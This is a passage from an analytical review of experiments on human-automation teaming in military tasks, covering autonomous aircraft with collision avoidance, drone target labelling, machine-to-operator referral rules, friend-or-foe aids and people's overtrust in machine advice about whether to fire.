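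Bowers and colleagues did include a group without familiarization, so they can say more confidently that the document changed something. The practice group is harder to interpret because, by the start of round 1, its members had already played a round with the agent and nobody else had. If they behaved differently at first, that could be because they knew the agent or because they were one round ahead in the game. Comparing their first main round with the control group's second would be a useful check. It would be better to add a group that practises the same game without the agent, to see whether its members are just as quick to hand over the weapons.

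The participants may also have been better suited to learning by trying things than from a document. None of them were taking part as soldiers, and nearly all were used to video games, where players normally learn by pressing buttons and seeing what happens. Military aircrews spend much of their training on manuals and set procedures, so they might get more out of a six-page document than these participants did, and be less inclined to try out Auto to see what the agent would do.

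## Handing over the flying while keeping the identification

Before building the reconnaissance game, the Georgia Tech group used its earlier flight simulator to study the opposite division of work. *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 28 people in which the automated pilot flew and the human on board classified ships. Most participants had never flown an aircraft. This suited the scenario the researchers gave them, in which the military has lost the satellite links that control its drones and so is putting newly recruited analysts aboard autonomous aircraft.

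Once a ship was within camera range, the map showed what it was, so the human didn't have to interpret blurred photographs. The job was mainly to decide which ships still needed checking and to keep track of what the cameras had found.

Participants worked with two versions of the pilot. The Waypoint pilot flew a fixed search pattern unless the human clicked on the map to send it somewhere else. It ignored enemy weapons, so the human had to notice the danger and steer around it. The Collision Avoidance pilot accepted the same clicks but steered around weapon ranges by itself.

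### How the pilot avoids weapons

The avoidance system uses a control barrier function, a number that is positive while the aircraft is safe and falls to zero at the edge of danger. For each enemy ship, this number, *h*, is the square of the aircraft's distance from the ship minus the square of the weapon's range. In its simplest form, the safety constraint is

rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a positive constant that the designers choose. The constraint limits how fast the aircraft may approach, and the limit tightens as it gets closer. Suppose a stationary ship's weapon reaches 6 kilometres and α is 0.05 per second (both figures are invented). An aircraft flying straight at the ship may close at up to 160 metres per second when it is 10 kilometres away, but at only about 46 when it is 7 kilometres away. At 6 kilometres it may not come any closer.

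At each moment, the software starts with the command that would take the aircraft where the pilot or the human wants to go. If that command is safe, the software leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it looks for the closest command that satisfies the constraint for every enemy ship at once. The guarantee holds only while such a command exists, and with many moving ships there may be none.

### Less damage, but perhaps less awareness

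Each participant flew with both pilots under a low and a high task load. *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, which appears to report the same experiment in more detail, gives the low load as 10 ships moving at 5 knots and the high load as 20 ships at 15 knots. The aircraft took hardly any damage under the low load, whichever pilot was flying. Under the high load, damage rose with the Waypoint pilot but stayed low in most flights with the Collision Avoidance pilot.

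Missions with the Collision Avoidance pilot took longer, but teams performed more consistently. Agbeyibor and colleagues combined damage and time, equally weighted, into a score from 0 to 1. Under high load, the middle half of the scores spanned 0.163 with the Waypoint pilot and 0.057 with the Collision Avoidance pilot. The researchers argue that this consistency would matter to a military that puts new recruits in the analyst's seat, because even the least skilled would do reasonably well.

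The Collision Avoidance pilot appeared to reduce situation awareness, which means knowing what is around you, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. After each flight, participants answered one question about the scene. Under high load, 70.3% passed with the Waypoint pilot and 44.4% with the Collision Avoidance pilot. Under low load, the choice of pilot made no difference.

This drop is weaker evidence than it looks. The percentages correspond to 19 and 12 of the 27 participants in the fuller analysis, a difference of seven people. The question also changed with the pilot. After the high-load Waypoint flight, participants had to say how many red targets had appeared, and an answer within one of the true number counted as correct. After the Collision Avoidance flight, they had to name the quarter of the search area with the fewest ships. Someone searching for enemy ships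 might well remember how many there were but not which quarter had the fewest ships. The fuller analysis gives p = 0.014 for the difference, but a significance test cannot separate the effect of the pilot from the effect of the question.

A loss of awareness is still plausible, because earlier research on automation found that people who supervise a machine often lose track of what it is doing. Eye trackers showed that participants looked at the control screen just as much with the Collision Avoidance pilot as with the other pilot, so looking away would not explain such a loss. They may have been following the ships they still had to classify rather than the aircraft's path.

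How the work is shared may matter as much as how much of it the machine does. In another mode, the AI pilot suggested a better search pattern on request, and the human had to accept or reject it. *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency* reports that under high load, this mode produced the highest awareness of the four tested. The human was still responsible for avoiding weapons, so either that responsibility or reviewing the suggestions could have kept people alert.

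### When the avoidance failed silently

In some high-load flights, the ships' weapon ranges overlapped or closed in so that the software could not find a command that satisfied every constraint. It then continued into weapon range without warning. Participants who did not reroute the aircraft by hand took damage.

Agbeyibor and colleagues say this happened in "a few instances", but they attribute five unusually high damage scores to it. Each participant apparently flew this condition once, so those scores would represent nearly one flight in five. Their damage chart leaves out another five extreme scores, and they do not say what caused them. The typical flight with the Collision Avoidance pilot was therefore very safe, but a substantial minority were not.

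They interpret the failures to step in as over-reliance. That is probably part of the explanation, since operators have little reason to watch a machine that has avoided every weapon so far. But the damage scores do not show how many people noticed a failure and steered clear, because those people would have taken little or no damage. In some cases there may also have been no safe path left. Participants could intervene only by clicking on a new waypoint, and many complained that the aircraft responded slowly and turned in wide arcs. By contrast, *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) describes Canadian test flights in which an onboard safety pilot could disengage the automation and take over the stick and rudder.

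In interviews afterwards, most participants said that in real life they would trust the pilot with general navigation in open water but would be reluctant to trust it with precise flying close to enemy ships. Those who had experienced a failure said it had lowered their trust. Yet in the simulator, some of them had let the pilot fly them into a weapon's range. Perhaps they became cautious only afterwards, or were too busy with the ships to act on doubts they already had. Either way, people's statements about what they would delegate near danger are a poor guide to what they will do while busy.

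### Authority without all the responsibility

Agbeyibor and colleagues compared people's opinions of all four modes in the companion study for the 2024 Human Factors meeting. That study also had 27 participants and the same design, so it is probably another analysis of the same experiment and should not count as independent confirmation.

| Mode | Who decides where to fly | Who must avoid weapons | Participants' opinion |
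|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | Human | Human | Neutral |
| Collaborative | Shared, as the pilot can refuse a waypoint | Human | Negative |
| Collision Avoidance | Human | Shared | Clear favourite |
| Search Optimization | Human, with suggestions on request | Human | Neutral |

People liked keeping the final say over the route while the machine helped protect them. Several said this let them plan further ahead. In the Collaborative mode, the pilot could overrule them and refused their waypoints without explanation, but they were still responsible for any damage. They found this mode by far the most frustrating, though the experiment can't separate the effect of the refusals from that of the missing explanations.

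The same group later tried to keep the safety benefit without the delay. In *Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions*, Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) tracked the gaze of 21 participants and used it to adjust α as they flew. While the operator looked at the control screen, α rose to as much as 100 times its minimum, which let the aircraft approach weapon ranges faster. It fell when the operator looked elsewhere, making the aircraft more cautious.

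The average mission took 229 seconds with the Waypoint pilot, 367 with ordinary collision avoidance and 241 with adaptive avoidance. Both forms of avoidance almost eliminated damage, although the software still occasionally failed when someone changed course at full speed on the edge of a weapon's range. The ships did not move in this version of the task, which made the problem easier than in 2024.

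The adaptive pilot depends on the assumption that an operator who is looking at the screen knows what is happening. The 2024 results give some reason to doubt this, because under high load participants looked at the screen more but did worse on the awareness questions. Jimenez Cortes and colleagues did not test awareness, so their pilot may sometimes relax its safety margin for someone who is looking at the right display but thinking about something else.

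Telling the operator more about the machine may also help. Georgia Tech's November 2025 notice *PhD Defense by Richard Agbeyibor* summarises a newer experiment with several agents, in which greater transparency improved both performance and teamwork quality. Transparency would also have helped with the silent failures of 2024, because with even a simple alarm, the analyst would have known when to take over.

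### Drones that label what they see

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) tested agents that offered opinions about what a target was, which the Georgia Tech pilots never did for ships. Each participant supervised four simulated drones looking for soldiers along several desert routes, and then had to choose a route free of enemies for a convoy. The drones flew themselves and photographed possible targets in every condition, but the conditions differed in who decided whether a soldier was friendly, neutral or an enemy.

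| Condition | What happened to each photographed target | Targets correctly identified | Workload (0–100) | Wrong routes, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | The human labelled it | 84.3% | 61.2 | 4 |
| Advice | The drone suggested a label and the human selected one | 85.0% | 60.8 | 0 |
| Consent | The drone preselected a label and the human confirmed or changed it | 89.1% | 54.0 | 1 |
| Veto | The drone filed its label and the human could change it later | 88.5% | 52.6 | 2 |

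The human made the judgement in Manual and took advice from the drone in both Advice and Consent. Only Veto delegated the judgement, because the drone decided the label unless the human went back to check.

Participants identified targets significantly better and had a lower workload under Consent and Veto than under Manual and Advice, but Consent and Veto did not differ significantly from each other. The improvement in identification was modest, at about four percentage points. The drones missed two targets per mission and mislabelled two more, so a participant who accepted every label and added nothing would have scored about 83% to 85%. Participants in the Advice condition did no better than that on average, even though they looked at the photographs themselves.

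Under Veto, participants left more of the drones' wrong labels uncorrected than in the other conditions, and found fewer of the targets that the drones had missed. Rebensky and colleagues attribute this to complacency, and recommend that drones detect objects while humans approve every identification. The uncorrected labels are stronger evidence for this recommendation than the route choices, because there were only two wrong routes under Veto and one under Consent.

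Participants' ratings of trust did not differ significantly between the conditions. Rebensky and colleagues also used the number of photographs that participants took themselves as a behavioural sign of distrust. This number was highest under Advice, but the overall test of trust and distrust together narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Taking photographs is also an ambiguous sign of distrust, because the drones did miss targets and a careful operator with time to spare should take some. The analysis left out six of the 49 people who completed the study because their trust ratings or photograph counts were extreme, although some of them were the people whose trust would have been most interesting to explain. It excluded another two for limited English.

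Rebensky and colleagues suspect that the wording mattered. Under Advice, a message might say that a drone "thinks" a soldier is friendly, whereas under Consent and Veto it would say that the drone had "marked" the soldier as friendly. They suggest that people are more likely to wonder about the reason when they read "thinks", because "marked" sounds settled. Some participants described Consent as more accurate than Advice, although the drones were equally accurate in both.

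The idea is reasonable but untested, because the wording and the controls changed together. Under Advice, people had to choose a label from a menu, while under Consent the label was already selected. One participant complained that Advice still required categorizing every target, which took time. The saved effort could explain much of Consent's advantage even if the wording had no effect. Testing this would require showing both messages with the same menu.

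### Why these operators kept different jobs

The experiments differed in who was in danger. For the analyst aboard the simulated aircraft, handing over the flying meant trusting the machine with their life. In the reconnaissance game, an operator who handed over weapon identification moved the danger to an aircraft with nobody in it. It makes sense to accept a clumsy machine pilot on the empty aircraft but refuse one on the analyst's. In the drone experiment, the operator was safe, but a wrong label could send a convoy past enemy soldiers.

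The tasks also differed in what operators could check. Operators supervising drones had the photograph beside the label and could catch a mistake if they looked. The analyst could see the aircraft and the weapon ranges on the map, but could not see that the avoidance software had stopped working until the aircraft was already heading into danger. Identifications in the reconnaissance game were never wrong, so operators who sent the agent gave up no chance to catch an error.

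The largest difference, though, may be what the designers allowed. The flight simulator had no button for asking the pilot to classify a ship. Its cameras must usually have shown enough detail to classify ships from outside weapon range, since teams using the Collision Avoidance pilot could finish with almost no damage. In the 2025 version, this pilot rejected any waypoint inside a weapon's range, so an analyst willing to take a hit for a closer look could not order one. In the reconnaissance game, by contrast, someone had to fly into range for every weapon.

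Rebensky and colleagues likewise assigned everyone to all four conditions in turn, so nobody chose how much of the labelling to hand over. Participants rated Consent the most effective, at 4.1 out of 5, but the difference from Veto, at 3.7, was not statistically significant. One person said of Veto, "I did not like the drone making the choices for me." These experiments therefore do not establish that operators prefer to delegate flying and keep identification. A better test would let the same people choose which of the two tasks to hand over, and vary whether they are aboard the aircraft that enters the weapon's range.

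## Accuracy and workload: when sharing the task reduces errors

Judging whether an operator has divided a labelling task well requires working out how many errors each possible division would produce. Giving every case to whichever side is more accurate may not be the best division, because a person's accuracy depends on how many cases they already have, and the two possible mistakes are seldom equally bad.

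### Counting the errors

Two rates describe how well a person or machine separates hostile objects from the rest.

true positive rate = hostile objects labelled hostile ÷ all hostile objects

false positive rate = non-hostile objects labelled hostile ÷ all non-hostile objects

From these, the expected number of errors is

errors = hostile objects × (1 − true positive rate) + non-hostile objects × false positive rate

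Suppose 30 objects approach a ship and ten of them are hostile. These object counts are invented, but the rates that follow come from the radar experiment described below. A machine with a true positive rate of 81% and a false positive rate of 18% will on average miss 1.9 hostile objects and wrongly flag 3.6 others, for a total of 5.5 errors. If an operator with rates of 87% and 4.6% labels seven of the objects, picked at random, the team's rates are averages of the operator's and the machine's, weighted by how many objects each labels. The expected errors fall to about 4.7. The operator is clearly more accurate than the machine but prevents less than one error on average, because the machine still labels the other 23 objects.

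If the operator and the AI examine the same object, the result depends on how the team settles disagreements. If their errors are independent, a team that calls an object hostile only when both agree will catch 70% of the hostile objects and wrongly flag fewer than 1% of the others, while a team that calls it hostile when either one does will catch 98% but wrongly flag 22%. In practice the errors are often not independent, because fog that blurs a picture for the operator may also blur it for the software. A second opinion then helps less than these figures suggest.

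Choosing between those two teams requires a price for each mistake. If correct labels cost nothing, it pays to call an object hostile when the probability that it is hostile exceeds

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If the penalty is 8 for a false alarm and 12 for a miss, the threshold is 40%. The threshold rises to 90% if shooting a friend is nine times as bad as letting an enemy pass.

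Researchers also separate a person's ability to tell the two groups apart from their readiness to say "hostile", which they measure as response bias. The usual measure of ability is sensitivity, *z*(true positive rate) − *z*(false positive rate), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Sensitivity is about 2.8 for the operator above and 1.8 for the machine, and someone who is only guessing scores zero. A person who becomes more willing to shoot will hit more enemies and more friends, perhaps with no change in sensitivity.

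A briefing alone can shift that readiness. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises a Canadian defence project in which 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whom to engage. When their instructions warned of a general threat, they reported more hostile contacts. They were not significantly better at spotting real ones, and they made slightly more false alarms, though that effect was marginal. A person's error rates therefore apply to the conditions in which they were measured, including the briefing and the workload.

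### How accuracy falls as the screen fills up

Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, used a simulated radar screen to measure the effect of workload. Participants clicked on moving dots to see details such as speed, altitude, origin, weapons and electronic emissions, and then labelled each dot hostile or non-hostile. The researchers gave them a decision tree to follow. Following it perfectly would give a true positive rate of 87% and a false positive rate of 4.6%.

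Each person played 24 two-minute rounds, each with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects to label. In earlier trials, people took 9 to 15 seconds to label each object, so most could finish 6 in time and hardly anyone could finish 15. When time ran out, the system labelled the remaining objects at random, with roughly even odds.

Kaza and colleagues found that a very simple model came within ten percentage points of the measured rates. In the model, a person takes 12 seconds per object, completes at most ten, and leaves the rest to the coin toss. The table shows the rates this model implies, next to those of the simpler decision tree that the machine used in a later experiment.

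| Who labels the objects | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Person with 6 or 9 objects | 87% | 5% |
| Person with 12 objects | 81% | 12% |
| Person with 15 objects | 75% | 20% |
| Machine, any number | 81% | 18% |

On these figures, the person does better than the machine at low loads and slightly worse on both measures with 15 objects. The exact load at which the machine overtakes the person is uncertain, because a tolerance of ten percentage points is larger than most of the gaps in the table.

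Labelling the objects the operator doesn't reach by coin toss also accounts for much of the decline. Kaza and colleagues chose this method for convenience and note that other applications could handle those objects differently. If the machine labelled them instead, then under the same model a team facing 15 objects would have a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 9%, which is better than the machine alone. Overloading the operator does far less harm when there is a reasonable default for the objects they don't reach.

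The measured rates probably make the average person's performance look better than it is, though. Kaza and colleagues excluded anyone who completed less than 55% of the objects, which removed 10 of the 28 participants. A heavy load affects the slowest people most, and a navy could not leave them out of its estimates.

### Which cases to pass to the human

Kaza and colleagues then reversed the usual direction of delegation. In their system, the machine processes the whole batch first, labels some objects itself and refers the rest to the operator, whose label is final. The operator does not see the machine's assessment, so this is not advice-taking.

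For each object, the machine calculates a probability *p* that it is hostile. If the machine labels the object itself, it picks the cheaper label, and the expected cost is the smaller of two numbers:

machine's cost = the smaller of *p* × (cost of a miss) and (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm)

If it refers the object to an operator who has *w* objects in total, the expected cost is

operator's cost = (1 − *p*) × FPR(*w*) × (cost of a false alarm) + *p* × (1 − TPR(*w*)) × (cost of a miss)

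where TPR and FPR are the operator's true and false positive rates at that load. The model can add a fixed charge for each referral, which Kaza and colleagues set at zero in their experiment. They call the machine's cost minus the operator's cost the referral index. It measures how much the team expects to save by passing on that object.

Here is the index for three invented objects, using the experiment's costs of 8 and 12 and assuming the operator has time to follow the decision tree properly.

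| Probability that the object is hostile | Machine's cost | Operator's cost | Referral index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 40% | 4.80 | 0.84 | 3.96 |
| 95% | 0.40 | 1.50 | −1.10 |

The second object deserves far more of the operator's time than the others. The third should stay with the machine even if the operator has nothing else to do. An operator who has not seen the machine's evidence will miss 13% of hostile objects, so asking for a fresh opinion on a near-certain threat makes a mistake more likely. A commander might still want a human to confirm every hostile label for legal or moral reasons, but in this model doing so reduces accuracy unless the operator can also see the machine's evidence.

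For a given load, the best policy is to refer the objects with the highest indices, because the team's total loss equals the loss if the machine labelled everything, minus the sum of the referred objects' indices. To find the best load, the machine repeats the calculation for every permitted number of referrals and keeps the number with the lowest total loss.

The repetition is necessary because each extra referral affects all the others. In another invented example, an operator has ten doubtful objects and mislabels 5% of them, or 0.5 on average. The machine can either label an eleventh object itself, with a 30% chance of error, or refer it to the operator. If it keeps the object, the expected total is 0.8 errors. If it refers the object, the operator has to hurry, and the error rate rises to 8% on all eleven, which makes 0.88 errors. The operator is much better than the machine at labelling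 the eleventh object, but the team does worse because hurrying adds 0.3 errors on the first ten. If the rate had risen only to 7%, the total would have been 0.77 and the referral would have been worthwhile.

An operator who decides alone what to check can easily miss this, because they will naturally ask whether they would do better than the machine on that object, and for the eleventh object they would.

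### How much the referral rule gained

Kaza and colleagues compared three policies. Blind allocation refers a fixed number of objects chosen at random, with the number based on how accurate the person and the machine generally are. Static allocation also fixes the number, but picks the objects with the highest indices. Optimal allocation chooses both the objects and the number for each batch.

In simulations of 25 settings, with 2,000 batches of 20 objects in each, optimal allocation had at least 15% lower cost than blind allocation in every setting. Static allocation did almost as well as the optimal policy, so nearly all the benefit came from choosing the right objects rather than from adjusting the operator's load between batches. This matters because a varying load can itself cause stress and fatigue, as Kaza and colleagues point out. They expect the optimal policy to have a larger advantage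 over static allocation where the ideal load varies more.

The researchers then tested the blind and optimal policies on 15 new participants, of whom they kept 14. Participants worked through 24 rounds with batches of 30 objects. The blind policy gave them seven objects per round, and the optimal policy gave them a similar number, rarely more than nine.

The optimal policy led to significantly lower costs (*t* = 25.61, p = 1.6 × 10⁻¹²). With 14 participants, this means the average reduction was nearly seven times the standard deviation of the reductions between individuals. Such a consistent effect is very rare in experiments on human behaviour, and it arose partly because much of the result did not depend on the participants. The machine labelled at least 21 of the 30 objects in a typical round. Under the optimal policy, it labelled the objects for which its confidence was highest, so it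 made fewer errors on its share regardless of who the participant was.

The result is good evidence that a machine should choose which objects to refer based on how uncertain its classifications are, rather than at random. But random referral is a rather easy baseline to beat, and hardly anyone would design a real system that way. A harder test would have compared the optimal policy with a simple rule, such as "refer the seven least certain", or with operators' own choices after seeing the machine's probabilities. The second comparison would also have shown how far people's delegation falls short of the optimal policy.

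### Aids that answer "friend"

Friend-or-foe aids leave the final decision to the operator, who has to know how reliable the aid's signal is. Armies became much more interested in these aids after the 1991 Gulf War, in which friendly fire killed 35 Americans and wounded 72, according to Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*. It is uncertain how common such deaths were before then. Kogler puts them at about 2% of casualties in the two world wars, while Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, cite estimates of 10% to 15%.

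With these aids, the shooter's equipment sends a coded signal at the target, and a transponder on a friendly vehicle or helmet replies. Dzindolet (2001), in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, describes two such systems, one using microwaves and the other a laser, and notes that they will reduce friendly fire if gunners rely on them appropriately. Misuse here means relying on an aid too much, and disuse means neglecting one that would help.

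Kogler tested a rifle-mounted aid with live ammunition. Twelve US military police officers fired at pop-up targets. Each scenario had ten threats and five friendly targets, which the soldiers could tell apart by their camouflage pattern. The aid was either always right or right 60% of the time. The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light, with 2% being close to conditions at dusk.

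The aid's reliability strongly affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot at (p < 0.001). Darker goggles also affected this number, by an amount that depended on the aid's reliability. Neither factor significantly affected the number of threats missed, although a moderate effect could have gone undetected with only 12 people. Using the aid did not slow the soldiers' shots enough to matter in practice. This is some of the most realistic evidence available because the soldiers used real rifles, but nobody shot back, and the friendly targets were boards identified by their camouflage.

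Bryant and Smith had 24 participants play a computer game in which they guarded a checkpoint while soldiers walked past one at a time. Each participant played with no aid, with a rifle-mounted aid, and with a hand-held map that marked friendly soldiers as blue dots. A light on the rifle turned blue if the target was a friend and stayed dark otherwise. Both aids helped participants hit more enemies and shoot fewer friends, and the two aids did not differ significantly on either measure.

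Participants in earlier trials had been so worried about shooting friends that they held their fire too often. Bryant and Smith therefore told the new participants that they had to stop every enemy fighter because the fighters were planning to attack an orphanage. The number of friends shot depends partly on that story, so the comparison between conditions is more informative than the counts.

### Why a reply and a silence deserve different reliance

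A blue light is strong evidence that the target is a friend, because only a friend can produce it unless the enemy has faked the signal, a risk that Bryant and Smith discuss. A dark light is much less informative, because the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. In the checkpoint game, the light stayed dark only for people who were not friends, so participants could rely on a dark light much more than soldiers could in the field.

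How much an operator can infer from a missing transponder reply depends on who is nearby. In this invented example, 10% of friendly transponders fail, and enemies and civilians never reply.

| People in the area | Number who do not reply | Share of them who are enemies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 friends, 50 enemies | 55 | 91% |
| 90 friends, 10 enemies | 19 | 53% |
| 60 friends, 10 enemies, 30 civilians | 46 | 22% |

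The equipment is equally good in all three rows, but a soldier who shoots at every silent target would usually hit an enemy in the first area and usually hit someone else in the third. Under the earlier 90% threshold, silence alone would justify shooting only in the first area, and only barely. The soldier can't work this out from a single figure such as "90% reliable", because it doesn't show which signal is likely to be wrong or how many of the people nearby are enemies.

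Bryant and Smith report that when the Battlefield Combat Identification System, an older American system for vehicles, received no answer, a recorded voice announced that the target was "unknown". This was sensible because the word reminds the gunner that the target still has to be identified, whereas a light that stays off leaves the gunner to decide what that means.

Baggage screening usually reverses the pattern, because weapons are rare. Suppose software scans 10,000 bags, ten of which contain a weapon, and that it detects 90% of the weapons but also flags 5% of the harmless bags (these figures are invented too). It will raise about 509 alarms, of which only nine, or fewer than one in fifty, are correct. Of the roughly 9,490 bags it doesn't flag, only one contains a weapon, so the absence of an alarm is nearly always correct.

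A screener should still act on every alarm, but should not treat it as proof that the passenger is armed. Opening a bag takes a few minutes and missing a gun could lead to deaths, so the threshold for searching is far below the 1.8% chance that an alarm is real. A rifle shot can't be undone, so the threshold for firing is high, and a probability that justifies a search can be far too low to justify a shot.

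People seem to respond differently to false alarms and missed targets. In several experiments, false alarms mainly made operators slower to respond to later alarms, while missed targets made them check more often when the aid was silent. But in at least one experiment, frequent false alarms also made people less willing to trust the aid when it was silent, perhaps because they had come to think the aid was poor overall.

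### Telling people how reliable the aid is

To interpret an aid's signals correctly, operators need some idea of how often each signal is wrong. They can learn this from experience, but a soldier's mistakes while learning could include shooting friendly troops, so researchers have tried telling people the error rates.

The Canadian project that Bryant summarises included an experiment on this by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands. They measured reliance by response bias, which is how ready a participant was to fire. For any aid, they could calculate how ready an ideal shooter would be, given how common enemies were and what each outcome was worth. A participant whose readiness differed from this ideal was relying on the aid too much or too little. This is better than counting how often people agreed with the aid, since even an ideal shooter should sometimes ignore it.

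Participants found it hard to estimate the aid's reliability. When the researchers told them the true figure, their trust and reliance became appropriate. Those who believed the aid was more reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more, but belief and reliance were not strongly correlated. Bryant concludes that belief affects reliance through trust. That is plausible, but correlations cannot show which came first, and a rough guess at a percentage would correlate weakly with almost anything.

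The same team found that how an aid was activated and how it gave feedback affected people's trust in it, but generally not how they used it. A soldier's complaints about a clumsy prototype may therefore be a poor predictor of whether they will follow its signal.

How the display shows the aid's reliability also matters. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson tested different ways of showing it alongside the aid's identification. People became better at telling friends from enemies with a graphic that grew dimmer and more degraded as reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when a single display combined reliability and identification than when the two were separate. Perhaps a shooter with a second or two to decide does not have time to read a percentage and apply it to a light somewhere else.

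Bryant and Smith's second experiment shows that disclosure does not always work. It again had 24 participants but used only the hand-held map. Bryant and Smith discarded one participant's results. In the first block, the map showed friendly soldiers' positions in real time. In the second, the positions were ten seconds old, and nobody told the participants. In the third, the delay continued but the participants knew about it, and in the fourth, the map showed positions in real time again.

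The delay did not significantly change the share of enemies people hit, which stayed above 90% throughout. But they shot significantly more friends during the delay, and about as many with the warning as without it. When the delay ended, the number fell back to its original level, so tiredness cannot explain the rise. Bryant and Smith note that military exercises have treated a ten-second delay like this one as a goal, and that existing systems typically lag by several minutes.

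The order of the blocks weakens the comparison between the warned and unwarned conditions. Everyone played a whole block with the delay before hearing about it, so some may have already worked it out. If so, the experiment is a poor test of the warning's effect. It still suggests that people who knew about the delay could not correct for it.

A likely reason is that the warning did not tell participants what to do. Someone told that an aid's silence is wrong one time in ten can demand more evidence before shooting, but someone told that the dots are ten seconds old has to work out where each friend has gone since. At a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second, that could be 15 metres in any direction. A friend who has walked away from their own dot looks like a figure with no dot, just as a friend can go unidentified when an aid's light stays dark. Participants leaned strongly towards shooting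 when the map was late, and the story about the orphanage probably contributed.

They could have ignored the map and relied on uniforms and weapons, but few people find it easy to disregard a display that was right a few minutes earlier. Building the warning into the map might work better, much as Neyedli and colleagues did with their fading graphic. Each dot could become a circle that widens as its data age, so that a figure 12 metres from a friend's last known position would still appear inside it.

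## Accepting or rejecting a machine's view of who is armed or hostile

Once a machine has labelled someone as armed or hostile, the operator has to decide whether to believe it. Three recent experiments studied this decision. American students and online volunteers usually adopted a robot's opinion, even though it was random. Australian officer cadets made much the same choices whether the labels on a video were right, wrong or absent. Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from software than when it came from people. These results are easier to reconcile than they look, mainly because the groups had very different chances to check the machine, but also because the researchers counted different things as bias.

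### A robot with random opinions

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, put people in charge of a simulated drone that visited 12 sites. At each site, the participant saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. The task therefore tested memory rather than the ability to recognise a weapon or a uniform.

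Participants answered, rated their confidence, heard the robot's view, answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot agreed with the first answer in half of the trials and disagreed in the rest, regardless of whether that answer was correct. Participants never found out whether they had been right. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and told them that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths.

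| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 US adults online |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Identifications reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw reversed after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot agreed, people kept their first answer about 98% of the time. The accuracy drops of 18.3 and 23.7 percentage points therefore apply only to the half of trials in which it disagreed. Over the whole mission, accuracy probably fell by about half as much.

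The accuracy of 41.3% is worse than a coin toss, even though the advice was random, because the robot was contradicting people who were right more often than not. If someone is right 65% of the time and a robot contradicts them at random, the robot is wrong in 65% of those disagreements. Anyone who always deferred to the robot would have been right in only about 35% of those trials.

Giving way was still a reasonable choice for someone who believed the robot was good at the task. Suppose the person is right with probability *p*, the robot is right with probability *r*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree,

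probability that the robot is right = *r*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*r*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *r*)]

Someone who thinks they are right 60% of the time and the robot is right 80% of the time should conclude that the robot is right in 73% of their disagreements. They should also expect to disagree with it in about five of the 12 trials. They actually disagreed in six, so the robot's behaviour gave them almost no sign that anything was wrong.

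In the second experiment, participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, giving it 3.78 out of 5 and themselves 2.85. They had little basis for this beyond one practice trial in which the robot had agreed with them, and the robot had warned them in its spoken introduction that it could make mistakes. Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, which fairly describes the belief. But the experiments don't show that people would keep following a machine after seeing it fail.

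The robot's appearance had little effect on how often people changed their answers. Students reversed their answers about as often for a projected robot as for a life-sized one in the room. Online, people reversed 67.9% of their identifications when an animated humanoid disagreed with them and 65.1% when a plain device showed a different answer in a text box. Military software usually looks much more like the text box, so the small difference is a reason to take the result seriously despite the staged setting.

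Participants were more likely to change a first answer of "enemies" than one of "civilians". In Holbrook and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of reversing an identification were about 1.6 times as high after "enemies" as after "civilians" in both experiments, roughly the difference between reversing 64% and 53% of the time. For the decision to fire, the odds were more than twice as high. So participants followed advice to spare a target more readily than advice to attack it. The researchers suggest that people may also be harder to persuade to cause harm in real decisions, though bad advice to hold fire can be deadly too.

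### Labels that made no detectable difference

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues gave 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy a task much closer to weapon identification. Each cadet played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission and watched 12 film clips of about 20 seconds each. A stranger appeared in each clip, and the cadet could shoot by clicking the mouse or let the clip run to its end. Cadets were ordered to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

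The researchers filmed two series of clips. In one, a stranger came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, in military or civilian clothing. In the other, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Some clips had no labels, while others had boxes and words imitating the output of Athena AI, a commercial system that recognises objects in video. The labels were correct in some of the labelled clips and wrong in others. A decision counted as correct if the cadet shot someone with a rifle or gun, or spared someone with a camera or phone.

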